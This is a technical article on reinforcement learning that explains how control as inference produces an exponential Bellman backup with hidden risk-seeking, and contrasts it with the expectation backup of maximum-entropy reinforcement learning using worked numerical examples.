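# Hidden risk-seeking in control as inference and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

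## Returns, risk attitudes and entropy

Reinforcement learning studies how agents learn to act from rewards. One approach, control as inference, treats choosing actions as a statistical problem in which we assume that the agent succeeded and infer which actions it probably took. In a related approach, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent collects reward and also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The two approaches lead to the same formulas when the environment is predictable. When the environment is random, however, assuming success also means assuming some good luck, so the resulting policy overvalues gambles with an attractive best case. This preference for risk is easy to overlook because it isn't written into the reward. The usual form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning doesn't have it, because it takes an ordinary average over what the environment may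 do next.

### Decision processes and the Bellman backup

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts in steps. At each step the process is in a state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the process moves to a next state s' with probability p(s'|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), and the return R is the sum of the rewards along it. The return can vary because the agent may draw its actions at random from π and because the environment draws the next state at random. The second kind of randomness is called environment noise, and the agent cannot choose its outcome.

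The value V(s) of a state is the average return from that state onwards. The classical way to find the policy with the highest value, which goes back to Richard Bellman in the 1950s, works backwards from the last step with two formulas:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]

V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a)

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards, and E averages over next states. This is the ordinary Bellman backup, which carries value from later states back to earlier ones. In problems without a last step, a discount factor between 0 and 1 usually multiplies V(s') to keep the sum of rewards finite.

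A machine is either running or broken, and its operator has two steps to go. While it is running, the operator can work it steadily for a reward of 4 or push it for a reward of 6. Steady work leaves it running, but pushing breaks it half the time. When it is broken, the operator can only repair it, which takes one step and gives a reward of 0. At the last step a breakdown no longer matters, so the operator pushes, and V(running) = 6 while V(broken) = 0. One step earlier, steady work has a value of 4 + 6 = 10 and pushing has a value of 6 + ½·6 + ½·0 = 9. Under the ordinary backup, the best plan is therefore to work steadily first and push last, for a certain return of 10. Pushing twice gives a return of 12 or 6 with equal probability.

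### Risk attitudes and certainty equivalents

An operator who pushes from the start gives up one unit of average return for a chance at 12. To describe such preferences, economists use a utility function u, an increasing function that converts returns into the quantity whose average the agent maximizes. Average utility has no natural unit, so it helps to convert it back into a return:

CE(R) = u⁻¹(E[u(R)])

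The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure return that the agent values as much as the gamble. *Particle Value Functions* (Maddison, Lawson and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the smallest sure payment for which the agent would give up one run in the environment. For a risk-neutral agent, it equals the average return. A risk-averse agent has a concave utility function (one that bends downwards) and accepts a sure return below the average. A risk-seeking agent has a convex utility function and gives up the gamble only for a sure return above the average.

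Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, illustrate the difference with two lotteries. The first pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and the second always pays 50. Both pay 50 on average, but most people choose the second.

### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson brought exponential utility to Markov decision processes in 1972, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, the paper that gave the field its name. For a positive temperature α the agent ranks policies by the average of exp(R/α), and the certainty equivalent is

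CE(R) = α log E[exp(R/α)]

The exponential function is convex, so this agent seeks risk. A negative α in the same formula gives a risk-averse agent, which prefers the policy with the smaller average of exp(R/α). For the lottery above, α = 1000 gives a certainty equivalent of about 82 and α = 100 gives about 700. With α = −1000 the value is about 32. As a positive α shrinks towards zero the certainty equivalent approaches the best return that has any chance of occurring, and as α grows it approaches the average. (Published formulas differ in sign and in whether they use α or 1/α. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, for instance, use a parameter that is negative for risk-seeking agents, and they remark that the literature has no agreed convention.)

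When α is large compared with the spread of returns, a simple approximation shows what the agent pays for. Write m for the average return. Expanding the exponential to second order gives E[exp((R − m)/α)] ≈ 1 + Var(R)/(2α²), since the first-order term averages to zero. Taking the logarithm, multiplying by α and adding m back gives

CE(R) ≈ E[R] + Var(R)/(2α)

The agent thus receives a bonus for variance, which doubles when the temperature is halved. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that the formula is exact when returns are Gaussian.

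For other distributions, the approximation can be badly wrong. Pushing the machine twice has mean 9 and variance 9. At α = 10 the approximation gives 9.45 and the exact certainty equivalent is 9.44, so the operator still prefers steady work, which has a return of 10. At α = 1 the approximation gives 13.5, which is more than the largest possible return from the machine. The exact value is 11.31, so the operator now prefers to push. The preference changes at a temperature of about 4.2. The exact value also depends on more than the mean and variance, because the exponential contains every power of the return. For the lottery at α = 1000, the approximation gives about 74 and the exact value is 82. Most of that gap comes from the skew created by the rare large prize.

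### Adding a constant and changing the scale

Suppose every return rises by a constant c. Then exp((R + c)/α) = exp(c/α)·exp(R/α), so the average utility of every policy is multiplied by the same positive factor and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Each policy's certainty equivalent rises by c.

Most utility functions lack this property. For example, suppose a risk-averse agent with square-root utility must choose between a sure 4 and a coin toss for 0 or 9. With nothing in hand, it takes the sure 4 (utility 2 against an average of 1.5). With 100 already in hand, it takes the coin toss, since the average of √100 and √109 is slightly above √104. Such an agent has to remember what it has earned so far, because the current state alone is not enough to determine its choice. Under exponential utility, as Maddison and colleagues explain, the decision is the same whatever the agent has already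 collected, and a backup over states remains possible. *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* gives the converse as a known result, that under mild regularity conditions only linear and exponential utilities have a risk attitude that does not change with wealth. The added constant must be the same for every trajectory. Adding c to the reward of each step can change the ranking if some trajectories last longer than others, even for a risk-neutral agent.

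Multiplying returns is a different matter. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, prove a rule that, in the notation used here, reads

CE of cR at temperature α = c × (CE of R at temperature α/c)

for positive c. Multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect on choices as dividing the temperature by c. At α = 10 the operator of the machine works steadily. If someone now records the same rewards in units a tenth the size, so that 4 and 6 become 40 and 60, and leaves α at 10, the operator behaves as at α = 1 and pushes. A risk-neutral agent would not notice the change. It follows that a temperature has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards, and that a programmer who rescales rewards for numerical convenience may alter the risk attitude without intending to.

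A discount factor γ also rescales returns, multiplying those that lie t steps ahead by γᵗ, so Hau and colleagues need a different temperature at each step, α/γᵗ in the present notation. The agent therefore becomes less sensitive to risk as time passes. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, stress that the best action in a state may then depend on the time step, even though nothing in the environment changes. Bahrami and colleagues keep the temperature fixed and apply the certainty equivalent again at every step. This restores a policy that does not depend on the time step, but their criterion is no longer the exponential utility of the total discounted return. The formulas below avoid this complication by omitting the discount factor.

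### Entropy, KL divergence and softmax choice

The entropy of a probability distribution q over a finite set measures how random it is:

H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x)

It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest, at log k, when all k outcomes are equally likely. The KL divergence measures how far q departs from another distribution p:

KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

KL(q||p) is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are equal. This follows from the inequality log y ≤ y − 1, which is strict unless y = 1. Setting y = p(x)/q(x) gives −KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) ≤ Σ (p(x) − q(x)) ≤ 0, where the sums run over outcomes with q(x) > 0. If any of these outcomes has p(x) = 0, the divergence is infinite.

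Softmax choice is a rule for picking among options with scores f(x). It gives each option a probability proportional to exp(f(x)/α). Facing the last step with the machine running, an operator who chooses in this way between rewards of 4 and 6 pushes 88% of the time at α = 1 and 55% of the time at α = 10. The normalizing sum leads to the log-sum-exp function,

α log Σ exp(f(x)/α)

which acts as a smoothed maximum. For the scores 4 and 6 at α = 1 it equals 6.13. That number has two parts: the average reward of the softmax operator, 5.76, and the entropy of the operator's choice, 0.37.

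### The log-sum-exp identity

The split into reward and entropy is an instance of a general fact. For any distribution p on a finite set, any function f and any α > 0,

α log E_p[exp(f/α)] = max over q of { E_q[f] − α KL(q||p) }

The left side is the certainty equivalent of exponential utility. The right side is the maximum, over all probabilities q that could replace p, of the average of f under q minus α times the divergence of q from p.

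The proof takes a few lines. Let Z = E_p[exp(f/α)] and define the tilted distribution q*(x) = p(x) exp(f(x)/α)/Z. For any q with finite KL(q||p), substituting this definition gives

KL(q||q*) = KL(q||p) − E_q[f]/α + log Z

Multiply by α and rearrange:

E_q[f] − α KL(q||p) = α log Z − α KL(q||q*)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q = q*. The maximum is therefore α log Z, reached only at q*.

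*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the result in much the same way and lists its names in other fields, including the Gibbs variational principle. If p is uniform over k options, then KL(q||p) = log k − H(q), and up to a constant the right-hand side becomes average reward plus α times entropy, the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. With a negative temperature, the same algebra yields a minimum, and a risk-averse agent values a gamble as though an opponent had chosen the odds, subject to a penalty equal to the scaled divergence from the true ones. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use a relation of this type to connect risk aversion with robust decision making.

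### Whose randomness?

The proof does not depend on what x stands for. If x is an action and p is a reference policy that the KL penalty discourages the agent from departing from, then q is a policy the agent can adopt, and q* is its best choice. If x is the next state, then p is the true transition probability, and q* describes an environment in which good outcomes are more likely. The agent cannot adopt that q*. For the pushed machine at α = 1, the tilted probability of still running at the next step is 99.75%, while the true probability is 50%, and nothing the operator does can raise it to 99.75%. The certainty equivalent of 11.31 is the average return under the tilted probabilities, 11.99, minus a KL penalty of 0.68.

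Published definitions differ in which randomness the exponential average covers. Hau and colleagues apply it to the total return, so it covers the agent's random actions and the environment's next states together. *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* (2024) contains a backup with an exponential average over next states and an ordinary one over actions, which agrees with the total-return criterion when the policy is deterministic. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) allows each node of a decision tree its own temperature. If the temperature is finite where the agent moves and infinite where the environment moves, the average over next states is ordinary, as in the expectation backup of standard maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. A single finite temperature at every node gives the exponential backup and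 a preference for risk. Both backups contain a log-sum-exp over actions, so an algorithm's attitude to risk can't be determined from that function alone, but only by checking whether the exponential average covers the agent's randomness or the environment's.

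## How conditioning on success changes the Bellman backup

Control as inference assumes nothing about risk, but its use of Bayes' rule leads to an exponential average over next states. The standard derivation comes from Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Zhu and Boedecker's (2026) course notes, *Control as Probabilistic Inference*, repeat its steps almost unchanged. Both texts mostly set the temperature to 1. The derivation below uses a general temperature α, which Levine mentions as a common modification.

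### The optimality variable

States, actions and next states form a chain of random variables, but the chain contains no reward. Levine therefore adds a binary variable O to every time step. It equals 1 if the step is "optimal", and its probability depends on the reward:

p(O = 1 | s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α)

The result is a probabilistic graphical model, a network of random variables in which arrows show dependencies. At each step, the state and action have arrows to the next state and to that step's optimality variable. "Optimal" is only a label here, so a step can count as optimal even if a better action was available. A step whose reward is lower by α is e ≈ 2.7 times less likely to count as optimal.

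Since a probability can't exceed 1, exp(r/α) is a valid probability only if the reward isn't positive. Levine notes that if the rewards have an upper bound, subtracting the largest reward is enough. Alternatively, exp(r/α) can serve as an unnormalized weight, because the calculation never uses the case O = 0. For the machine that breaks half the time when its operator pushes it, subtracting 6 from every reward gives 0 for pushing, −2 for steady work and −6 for a repair. Every trajectory has two steps, so the shift doesn't affect any ranking. At α = 1, the three actions count as optimal with probabilities 1, 0.135 and 0.0025.

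The model also needs a prior p(a|s), the probability of each action before anything is known about success. Levine makes it uniform. Now suppose that every step was optimal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory is then proportional to

p(s₁) · Π p(a|s) · Π p(s'|s,a) · exp(R/α)

where the products run over the steps and s₁ is the first state. The exponentials of the separate rewards have multiplied into the exponential of the return R.

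If transitions are deterministic and every state offers the same number of actions, the factors before the exponential are equal for all feasible trajectories from a given start, so the trajectory with the highest return is the most probable. This no longer holds in general when transitions are random, because a trajectory can have a high return through good actions or through luck, and the formula raises its probability in either case. In the machine example, the trajectory in which the operator pushes, the machine survives and the operator pushes again has 69% of the posterior probability. Working steadily and then pushing has 19%, although that plan has the higher average return.

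### Backward messages

To get a policy from this posterior, Levine uses a standard algorithm for chains of random variables, which passes numbers called messages backwards from the last step. Let success mean that the current step and all later ones are optimal. The message β(s,a) is the probability of success after taking action a in state s, and β(s) is the probability of success when the action is still to come from the prior. At the last step,

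β(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α)

and at every earlier step,

β(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α) · Σ p(s'|s,a) β(s')

where the sum runs over next states. The current step has to be optimal, and then all remaining steps have to be optimal from whichever state the environment draws. The message for a state averages over actions:

β(s) = Σ p(a|s) β(s,a)

Bayes' rule then gives the conditioned policy, the probability of each action given success:

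p(a | s, success) = p(a|s) β(s,a)/β(s)

Whether earlier steps were optimal makes no difference, because in a Markov process the past affects the future only through the current state.

For the machine, the last step gives β(running) = ½(1 + 0.135) = 0.568 and β(broken) = 0.0025. One step earlier, the message is 0.135 × 0.568 = 0.077 for steady work and ½ × 0.568 + ½ × 0.0025 = 0.285 for pushing. The conditioned policy therefore pushes 79% of the time.

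### From messages to values

Messages are probabilities, and logarithms turn them back into quantities on the scale of rewards. Define Q(s,a) = α log β(s,a) and V(s) = α log β(s). Taking logarithms in the recursion gives the exponential backup,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V(s')/α)]

together with

V(s) = α log Σ p(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

and the conditioned policy becomes p(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α), a softmax choice weighted by the prior. (Levine drops the uniform prior from the formula for V. This only adds a constant per step if all states have the same number of actions. The broken machine has one action and the running machine has two, so the numbers here keep the prior.)

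When transitions are deterministic, there is only one next state, so the logarithm cancels the exponential. The exponential backup and the expectation backup, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')], then both reduce to Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'). They agree even if the policy is random, since only the transitions matter. When transitions are random, Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average) implies that the exponential backup never gives a lower Q than the expectation backup for the same V. The two are equal only if V is the same at every next state that can occur, so noise that doesn't affect later reward doesn't make them differ.

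Pushing the machine is not harmless in this sense. With V(running) = −0.57 and V(broken) = −6, the expectation backup gives −3.28 for pushing and −2.57 for steady work, so a softmax operator pushes 33% of the time. The exponential backup leaves steady work at −2.57 but raises pushing to −1.26, so the operator pushes 79% of the time. This increase comes entirely from moving the average from outside the logarithm to inside it.

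Levine calls the exponential backup "peculiar" and the resulting Q-values optimistic, because one very good next state can dominate the average even if likely alternatives are terrible. Researchers who want a risk-seeking agent use the same average on purpose. *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents that maximize a certainty equivalent with a risk parameter β, which is positive for risk-seekers and corresponds to 1/α here. Their Bellman equation is the exponential backup with a hard maximum over actions, and the paper contrasts it with the linear equation of a risk-neutral agent.

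### Tilted dynamics

The same conditioning also changes the transition probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a next state given success is its true probability times the probability of success from there, divided by a normalizing constant. The factor for the current reward cancels, which leaves the tilted dynamics:

p(s' | s, a, success) = p(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')/α)/Z

with Z = E[exp(V(s')/α)], the average that appears inside the logarithm of the exponential backup. For the pushed machine, the tilted probability of still running is 99.6%. If the first state is random, conditioning tilts its distribution as well, in favour of good starting points.

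Someone who learns that both steps were optimal and that the operator pushed first should be 99.6% certain that the machine survived. That figure is wrong as a forecast of what pushing will do, because the machine will break half the time. The posterior over trajectories combines the conditioned policy with the tilted dynamics, so it differs from the distribution of trajectories an agent produces by following that policy under the real dynamics.

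### Altering transitions at a price

The log-sum-exp identity shows what kind of planning this amounts to. The tilted dynamics are the transition probabilities q that maximize the average of V(s') minus α times the KL divergence from the true probabilities p. Applying the identity to actions and next states at every step gives, from a fixed first state,

α log p(success) = max over π, q of E[R − α Σ KL(π||prior) − α Σ KL(q||p)]

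where the average on the right uses the policy π and the transitions q. The agent plans as if it could choose both, paying a penalty for departing from the prior and another for departing from the true dynamics. Levine explains the risk-seeking in these terms, as unrealistic control over the environment. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) puts it more simply: such an agent considers the environment's move as if it were its own.

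Only the choice of q causes trouble, because an agent can change its policy but not the transition probabilities. The penalty for imagining better transitions is also small where it should be large. Suppose an action leads to disaster with probability ε. If the forecast omits the disaster and rescales the other outcomes, its KL divergence from the true transition distribution is log(1/(1 − ε)), which is about ε when ε is small. The penalty is α times this divergence, so it depends on how likely the disaster is but not on how bad it is. At α = 1, removing a 1% chance of disaster adds a penalty of about 0.01, whether the damage is 10 or 10 million. This is why bad outcomes disappear from the agent's forecast. Changing the reward for a broken machine from −6 to −1000 would lower the value of pushing by 0.004 under the exponential backup and by 497 under the expectation backup. Levine warns that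 policies of this kind can lead to disastrous results.

Treating a good outcome of probability p as certain incurs a similarly modest penalty of α log(1/p), which is 13.8α for a chance of one in a million. A reward that exceeds the alternatives by more than this is enough to attract the agent. The agent can't treat an impossible outcome as certain, because the KL divergence would be infinite, but any positive probability is enough if the reward is sufficiently large.

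### What the definition of optimality contributes

It is possible to tell the story without any imagined control over the environment. Fix a policy π and ask how probable it is that every step is optimal. The answer is

p(all steps optimal | π) = E[exp(R/α)]

where the average uses the true transitions. An agent that maximizes this probability has no appetite for risk where optimality is concerned. The event either happens or doesn't, and the agent simply makes it as likely as possible. The same agent maximizes an exponential utility of return, because exp(r/α) was the definition of the probability of optimality. On this reading the convex function entered in the first line of the derivation, and Bayes' rule only passed it on.

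*Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2010) describes the same gap in terms of costs. For a single trajectory, the cost equals minus the logarithm of the probability of success. For a policy, which produces many trajectories, Jensen's inequality shows only that minus the log-probability of success is at most the expected cost. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) The policy most likely to succeed therefore does not necessarily have the lowest expected cost.

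The risk-seeking depends on how success is defined, here as an exponential of the reward. Suppose instead that a single decision has possible rewards between 0 and 1, and that the probability of success equals the reward. The probability of success after an action is then its average reward, so the same use of Bayes' rule ranks actions in a risk-neutral way. Conditioning on success still tilts the forecast towards good outcomes, so a tilted forecast is not enough to produce risk-seeking.

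Other functions from reward to probability of success give other attitudes to risk. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), which studies exploration under two kinds of noise, bases its model on a logistic sigmoid of the discounted reward and derives the exponential version only as an alternative. In a single decision, an agent maximizing a sigmoid probability of success would seek risk where rewards are negative, because the sigmoid curves upwards there, and avoid it where they are positive.

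Changing the definition of the optimality probability is harder when there are many steps. If each step has its own optimality variable, the probabilities multiply, while rewards add. For the product to depend only on the sum of the rewards, each probability must be an exponential function of that step's reward, up to a constant factor and the choice of temperature (assuming that it varies continuously with reward). In *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, Toussaint notes that conditioning on reward at every step does not maximize expected return, and that a logarithmic transformation doesn't help. Using another definition therefore requires changing the graph too.

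*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the exponential a modelling assumption, chosen so that the posterior matches entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, and calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference. Both descriptions are fair, because the optimism requires both the exponential and exact inference. Levine repairs the method by keeping the exponential but not letting inference alter the transitions, which gives the expectation backup. Keeping exact inference but making the probability of success linear in the return also gives a risk-neutral ranking.

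Still, the definition of success seems more to blame, since every application of Bayes' rule in the derivation is valid and the messages average over the true transition probabilities throughout. In a deterministic environment, using exp(r/α) is harmless because any increasing function of the return leaves the ranking of action sequences unchanged. But when transitions are random, averaging the exponential of the return can rank actions differently from averaging the return itself.

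One can also weaken the effect while keeping both ingredients. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, repeatedly condition, using each round's policy as the prior for the next. They show that the sequence converges to the policy that maximizes the exponential utility, which a single round only approaches. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) obtains the single-round policy as a limit of risk-sensitive control problems and calls it risk-seeking in that sense. In a one-step problem, n rounds make the probability of an action proportional to its prior probability times β(s,a)ⁿ. The agent then chooses as sharply as it would at temperature α/n, but the average over environment noise still uses temperature α. Many rounds at a high α therefore give a policy that is both nearly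 deterministic and nearly risk-neutral, which a single round can't do.

### Early work on planning as inference

The idea of replacing utility with a random "success event" long predates its use in reinforcement learning. Toussaint traces it to 1980s work on influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions and chance events. In that work, the probability of success was proportional to total utility, so maximizing that probability meant maximizing expected utility. Rawlik and colleagues (2010) report that others have named Raiffa (1969) and von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947) as forerunners. They also distinguish this tradition from the one Levine's model continues, which treats cost as an energy and exponentiates it.

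Hagai Attias brought inference to planning in Markov decision processes in 2003. As Toussaint recounts, Attias fixed the number of steps, conditioned on being in a goal state at the end, and computed the most probable sequence of actions. The method had no reward to exponentiate. With a uniform prior over action sequences, it picks the sequence most likely to reach the goal. This is reasonable if reaching the goal is all that matters, although a fixed sequence can't react to what happens on the way. It doesn't in general maximize expected return. Raiko and Tornio independently introduced the same idea for continuous control in 2005 and named it "optimistic inference control".

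In 2006, Toussaint and Amos Storkey recovered expected return by treating the policy as an unknown parameter and maximizing the likelihood of observing a reward. Their model is a mixture of processes of different lengths, each with one reward event at its end and weighted by a discount factor raised to the power of its length. The likelihood of reward is a weighted sum over these lengths, rather than a product over separate optimality variables, so it is proportional to the expected discounted return, and maximizing it is risk-neutral. The inference has to be repeated in a loop, known as expectation maximization, because the best action now depends on a future policy that is still changing.

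In another line of work, the control problem itself lets the agent choose the transition probabilities. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) builds on problems of this kind that Emanuel Todorov and Bert Kappen introduced separately. The agent incurs a cost for each state it visits and a KL penalty for departing from the "free" dynamics, the way the system moves without control. Minimizing the total gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its probability under the free dynamics times the exponential of minus its cost. Backward messages compute this solution.

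The formulas match those of Levine's conditioned model, but they contain no hidden assumption about luck. In one example, a block-stacking task, the free dynamics pick a block and a direction at random. The solution replaces these random moves with useful ones, such as unpacking a tower of four blocks and rebuilding it two places further on. The agent controls all the randomness, so it can adopt the tilted probabilities as its policy.

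Rawlik and colleagues objected in 2010 that few systems allow such control. In their example, an action moves a point along a line and Gaussian noise is added to its position. Tilting by the exponentiated cost produces a distribution narrower than the noise. No action can produce that distribution, because the agent can shift the noise or add more randomness but can't remove any.

Rawlik and colleagues' 2012 paper contains both kinds of backup. When they minimize the KL divergence between a policy's trajectories under the true dynamics and the conditioned trajectories, the average over next states stays outside the logarithm. When they condition repeatedly, they obtain exponential utility. They also point out that Toussaint's approximate inference control, a method for planning robot movements, amounts to one round of conditioning, and that its maximum-likelihood policy would be approximately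 optimal for a risk-seeking agent. They published this six years before Levine's tutorial made it widely accessible.

### Checking a paper or a program

Terminology doesn't reliably show which backup an algorithm uses, because the words "soft" and "inference" can be used for either. Zhu and Boedecker write Q and V for both backups, a few pages apart. Rawat derives the exponential backup correctly, then describes exact message passing in a table of states as soft value iteration. If that term refers to his soft Bellman equations, the description is correct only for deterministic transitions.

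The expectation and exponential backups agree when transitions are deterministic. Otherwise, a reader can reliably tell them apart by checking what is averaged over next states in the line that carries value from the next state to the current one. A log-sum-exp over actions doesn't distinguish them. The expectation backup averages V(s'), while the exponential backup averages exp(V(s')/α), even if the equation contains no logarithm. Messages have this exponential form. *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* also reaches it by exponentiating both sides of its Bellman equation.

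| What the paper or program computes | Backup |
|---|---|
| r + E[V(s')] | expectation |
| r + α log E[exp(V(s')/α)] | exponential |
| exp(r/α) · E[β(s')] | exponential, before taking the logarithm |
| least-squares fit of Q to r + V(s'), with sampled s' | expectation |
| least-squares fit of exp(Q/α) to exp((r + V(s'))/α), with sampled s' | exponential |

Programs that learn from samples often leave the averaging to the fitting step, because a least-squares fit with enough data and a flexible enough model converges to the mean of its targets. As a result, a programmer who codes the exponential backup but uses a single sampled next state for each target gets the expectation backup instead. With only one sample, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so each target is r + V(s'), and the fit averages these targets.

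When the code is hard to follow, a small test shows which backup it uses. The test sets α to 1 and has an action with zero reward and two equally likely next states, with values 0 and −1000. The expectation backup returns −500, and the exponential backup returns −0.69.

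## Measuring how strong the risk-seeking is

How much the exponential backup distorts a decision depends on the temperature, the scale of the rewards, the rarity of large rewards and the number of noisy steps. For example, suppose an agent has two actions that have equal prior probability and give no immediate reward. The safe action leads to a state worth 1. The risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state worth −1, so its expected value is 0.1.

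### One gamble in full

At α = 1 the expectation backup values the risky action at 0.1 and the safe action at 1. A softmax agent then gambles with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.9)), or 29%. The exponential backup gives

Q(risky) = log(0.1·e¹⁰ + 0.9·e⁻¹) = log(2202.65 + 0.33) = 7.70

and the agent gambles 99.9% of the time. The losing outcome has a 90% chance of occurring, but it contributes only 0.33 to a sum of 2203.

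Under the tilted dynamics, the probability of winning is 99.98%. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls this "optimistic inference" and describes it as a known problem with planning by conditioning on a goal. The real probability of winning is still 10%, so the conditioned policy earns 0.10 per decision on average. The softmax agent with the expectation backup earns 0.74, and an agent that always chooses the safe action earns 1.

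### Lowering the temperature makes it worse

The same gamble at other temperatures gives the following figures.

| α | Value of the gamble, exponential backup | Tilted probability of winning | Gambles, exponential backup | Gambles, expectation backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.77 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 7.70 | 99.98% | 99.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.71 | 81% | 71% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 25% | 49.6% | 47.8% |
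| 100 | 0.16 | 11% | 49.8% | 49.8% |

The two actions tie under the exponential backup when 0.1·exp(9/α) + 0.9·exp(−2/α) = 1, at about α = 8.5. The variance approximation is rougher but easier to compute. If the gamble's mean is Δ below the sure value, the variance bonus offsets this when α is about Var/(2Δ). Here the variance is 10.89 and Δ is 0.9, which gives 6.05. The exact figure is higher because the gamble is skewed towards a rare win.

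Levine writes that the solution approaches standard optimal control as α goes to zero. This is true of the maximum-entropy objective with fixed transitions, where a lower temperature only makes the choice of action sharper. In the exponential backup the same temperature also governs the average over next states. As α approaches zero, that average turns into a maximum:

Q(s,a) → r(s,a) + max of V(s') over all next states that can occur

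The agent then plans for the best possible next state, however unlikely. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) state the corresponding result for risk-averse agents, whose valuation of a gamble approaches its worst outcome. In the table, lowering α from 10 to 0.1 moves the expectation agent almost entirely to the safe action and the exponential agent almost entirely to the gamble.

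Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem either, because the choice becomes nearly random before the risk-seeking disappears. For this gamble, the conditioned policy chooses the better action at most 50.8% of the time, near α = 15.9. Lowering α to sharpen the choices of an agent that gambles too often will therefore make it gamble more.

### Reward scale and rare prizes

Multiplying rewards by a constant has the same effect on choices as dividing the temperature by it, so the table also shows the effect of changing units. Recording the payoffs as 1, −0.1 and 0.1 instead of 10, −1 and 1, while leaving α at 1, makes the agent behave as in the row for α = 10, where it gambles 49.6% of the time instead of 99.9%.

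Rare prizes have a stronger effect than their contribution to the mean suggests. Each gamble below has a loss of 1 and a mean of 0.1, and the alternative is still a sure 1. The expectation backup assigns all three gambles the same value.

| Chance of the prize | Prize | Value at α = 1, exponential backup | Temperature at which the actions tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.70 | 8.5 |
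| 1% | 109 | 104.39 | 99 |

When the prize dominates the average, the value is close to the prize minus α log(1/p). Making the prize ten times rarer lowers the value by only 2.3α, while enlarging the prize to keep the expected reward the same raises the value by almost the full increase. A temperature that keeps risk-seeking small for common, moderate gambles may therefore be far too low for an environment with a few rare, large prizes.

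### More noisy steps

Suppose one action commits the agent to several independent gambles whose payoffs add up. The average of the exponential of a sum of independent quantities is the product of the averages of their exponentials, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The certainty equivalents therefore add, and so do their excesses over the means. Ten copies of the gamble have a total mean of 1, but the exponential backup values them at 77.0 when α = 1, compared with 10 for ten sure payments of 1. The tie temperature stays at 8.5 because both sides of the comparison grow tenfold, but below that temperature the agent prefers the gambles much more strongly.

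Small disturbances add up in the same way. Suppose each next state on a route gives a reward of 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. At α = 1, each step's randomness adds 0.005 to the value of the route, so a thousand steps add 5. The agent would choose this route over one with the same mean reward and no randomness, even if the second route came with a guaranteed bonus of almost 5.

The excess is larger when one random outcome affects many payments. If a single draw decides all ten payments, the agent receives 100 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The mean is still 1, but the value rises from 77.0 to 97.7. Noise early in an episode can decide everything that follows, so it distorts choices more than separate disturbances of the same size at each step.

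### Discounting as a chance of ending

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ has the same effect as a probability 1 − γ that the process ends at each step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) takes this identity from Puterman's 1994 textbook and notes that it may misrepresent environments where the chance of ending depends on the state or the action. Levine uses it to add discounting to control as inference: every action leads with probability 1 − γ to an absorbing state (one that the process never leaves) with zero reward. The tutorial says that this modification is trivial for both backups. It is easy to write down, but in the exponential backup it does not multiply future value by γ. It gives

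Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log(γ E[exp(V(s')/α)] + 1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the expectation backup (ordinary discounting) reduces a sure future value of 10 to 9, while the exponential backup reduces it to 9.89. As long as the future value is large compared with α, each step of the exponential backup subtracts about α log(1/γ), here 0.105, instead of removing a tenth. After ten steps, the value is 8.95 under the exponential backup and 3.49 under the expectation backup.

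A negative future value shrinks toward zero much faster, because ending is now the better outcome. A future value of −10 becomes −2.30 instead of −9, and the tilted probability of ending is 99.96% instead of 10%. Subtracting the largest reward from every step keeps the optimality probabilities valid, but it may therefore change the ranking of actions when the process can end at random.

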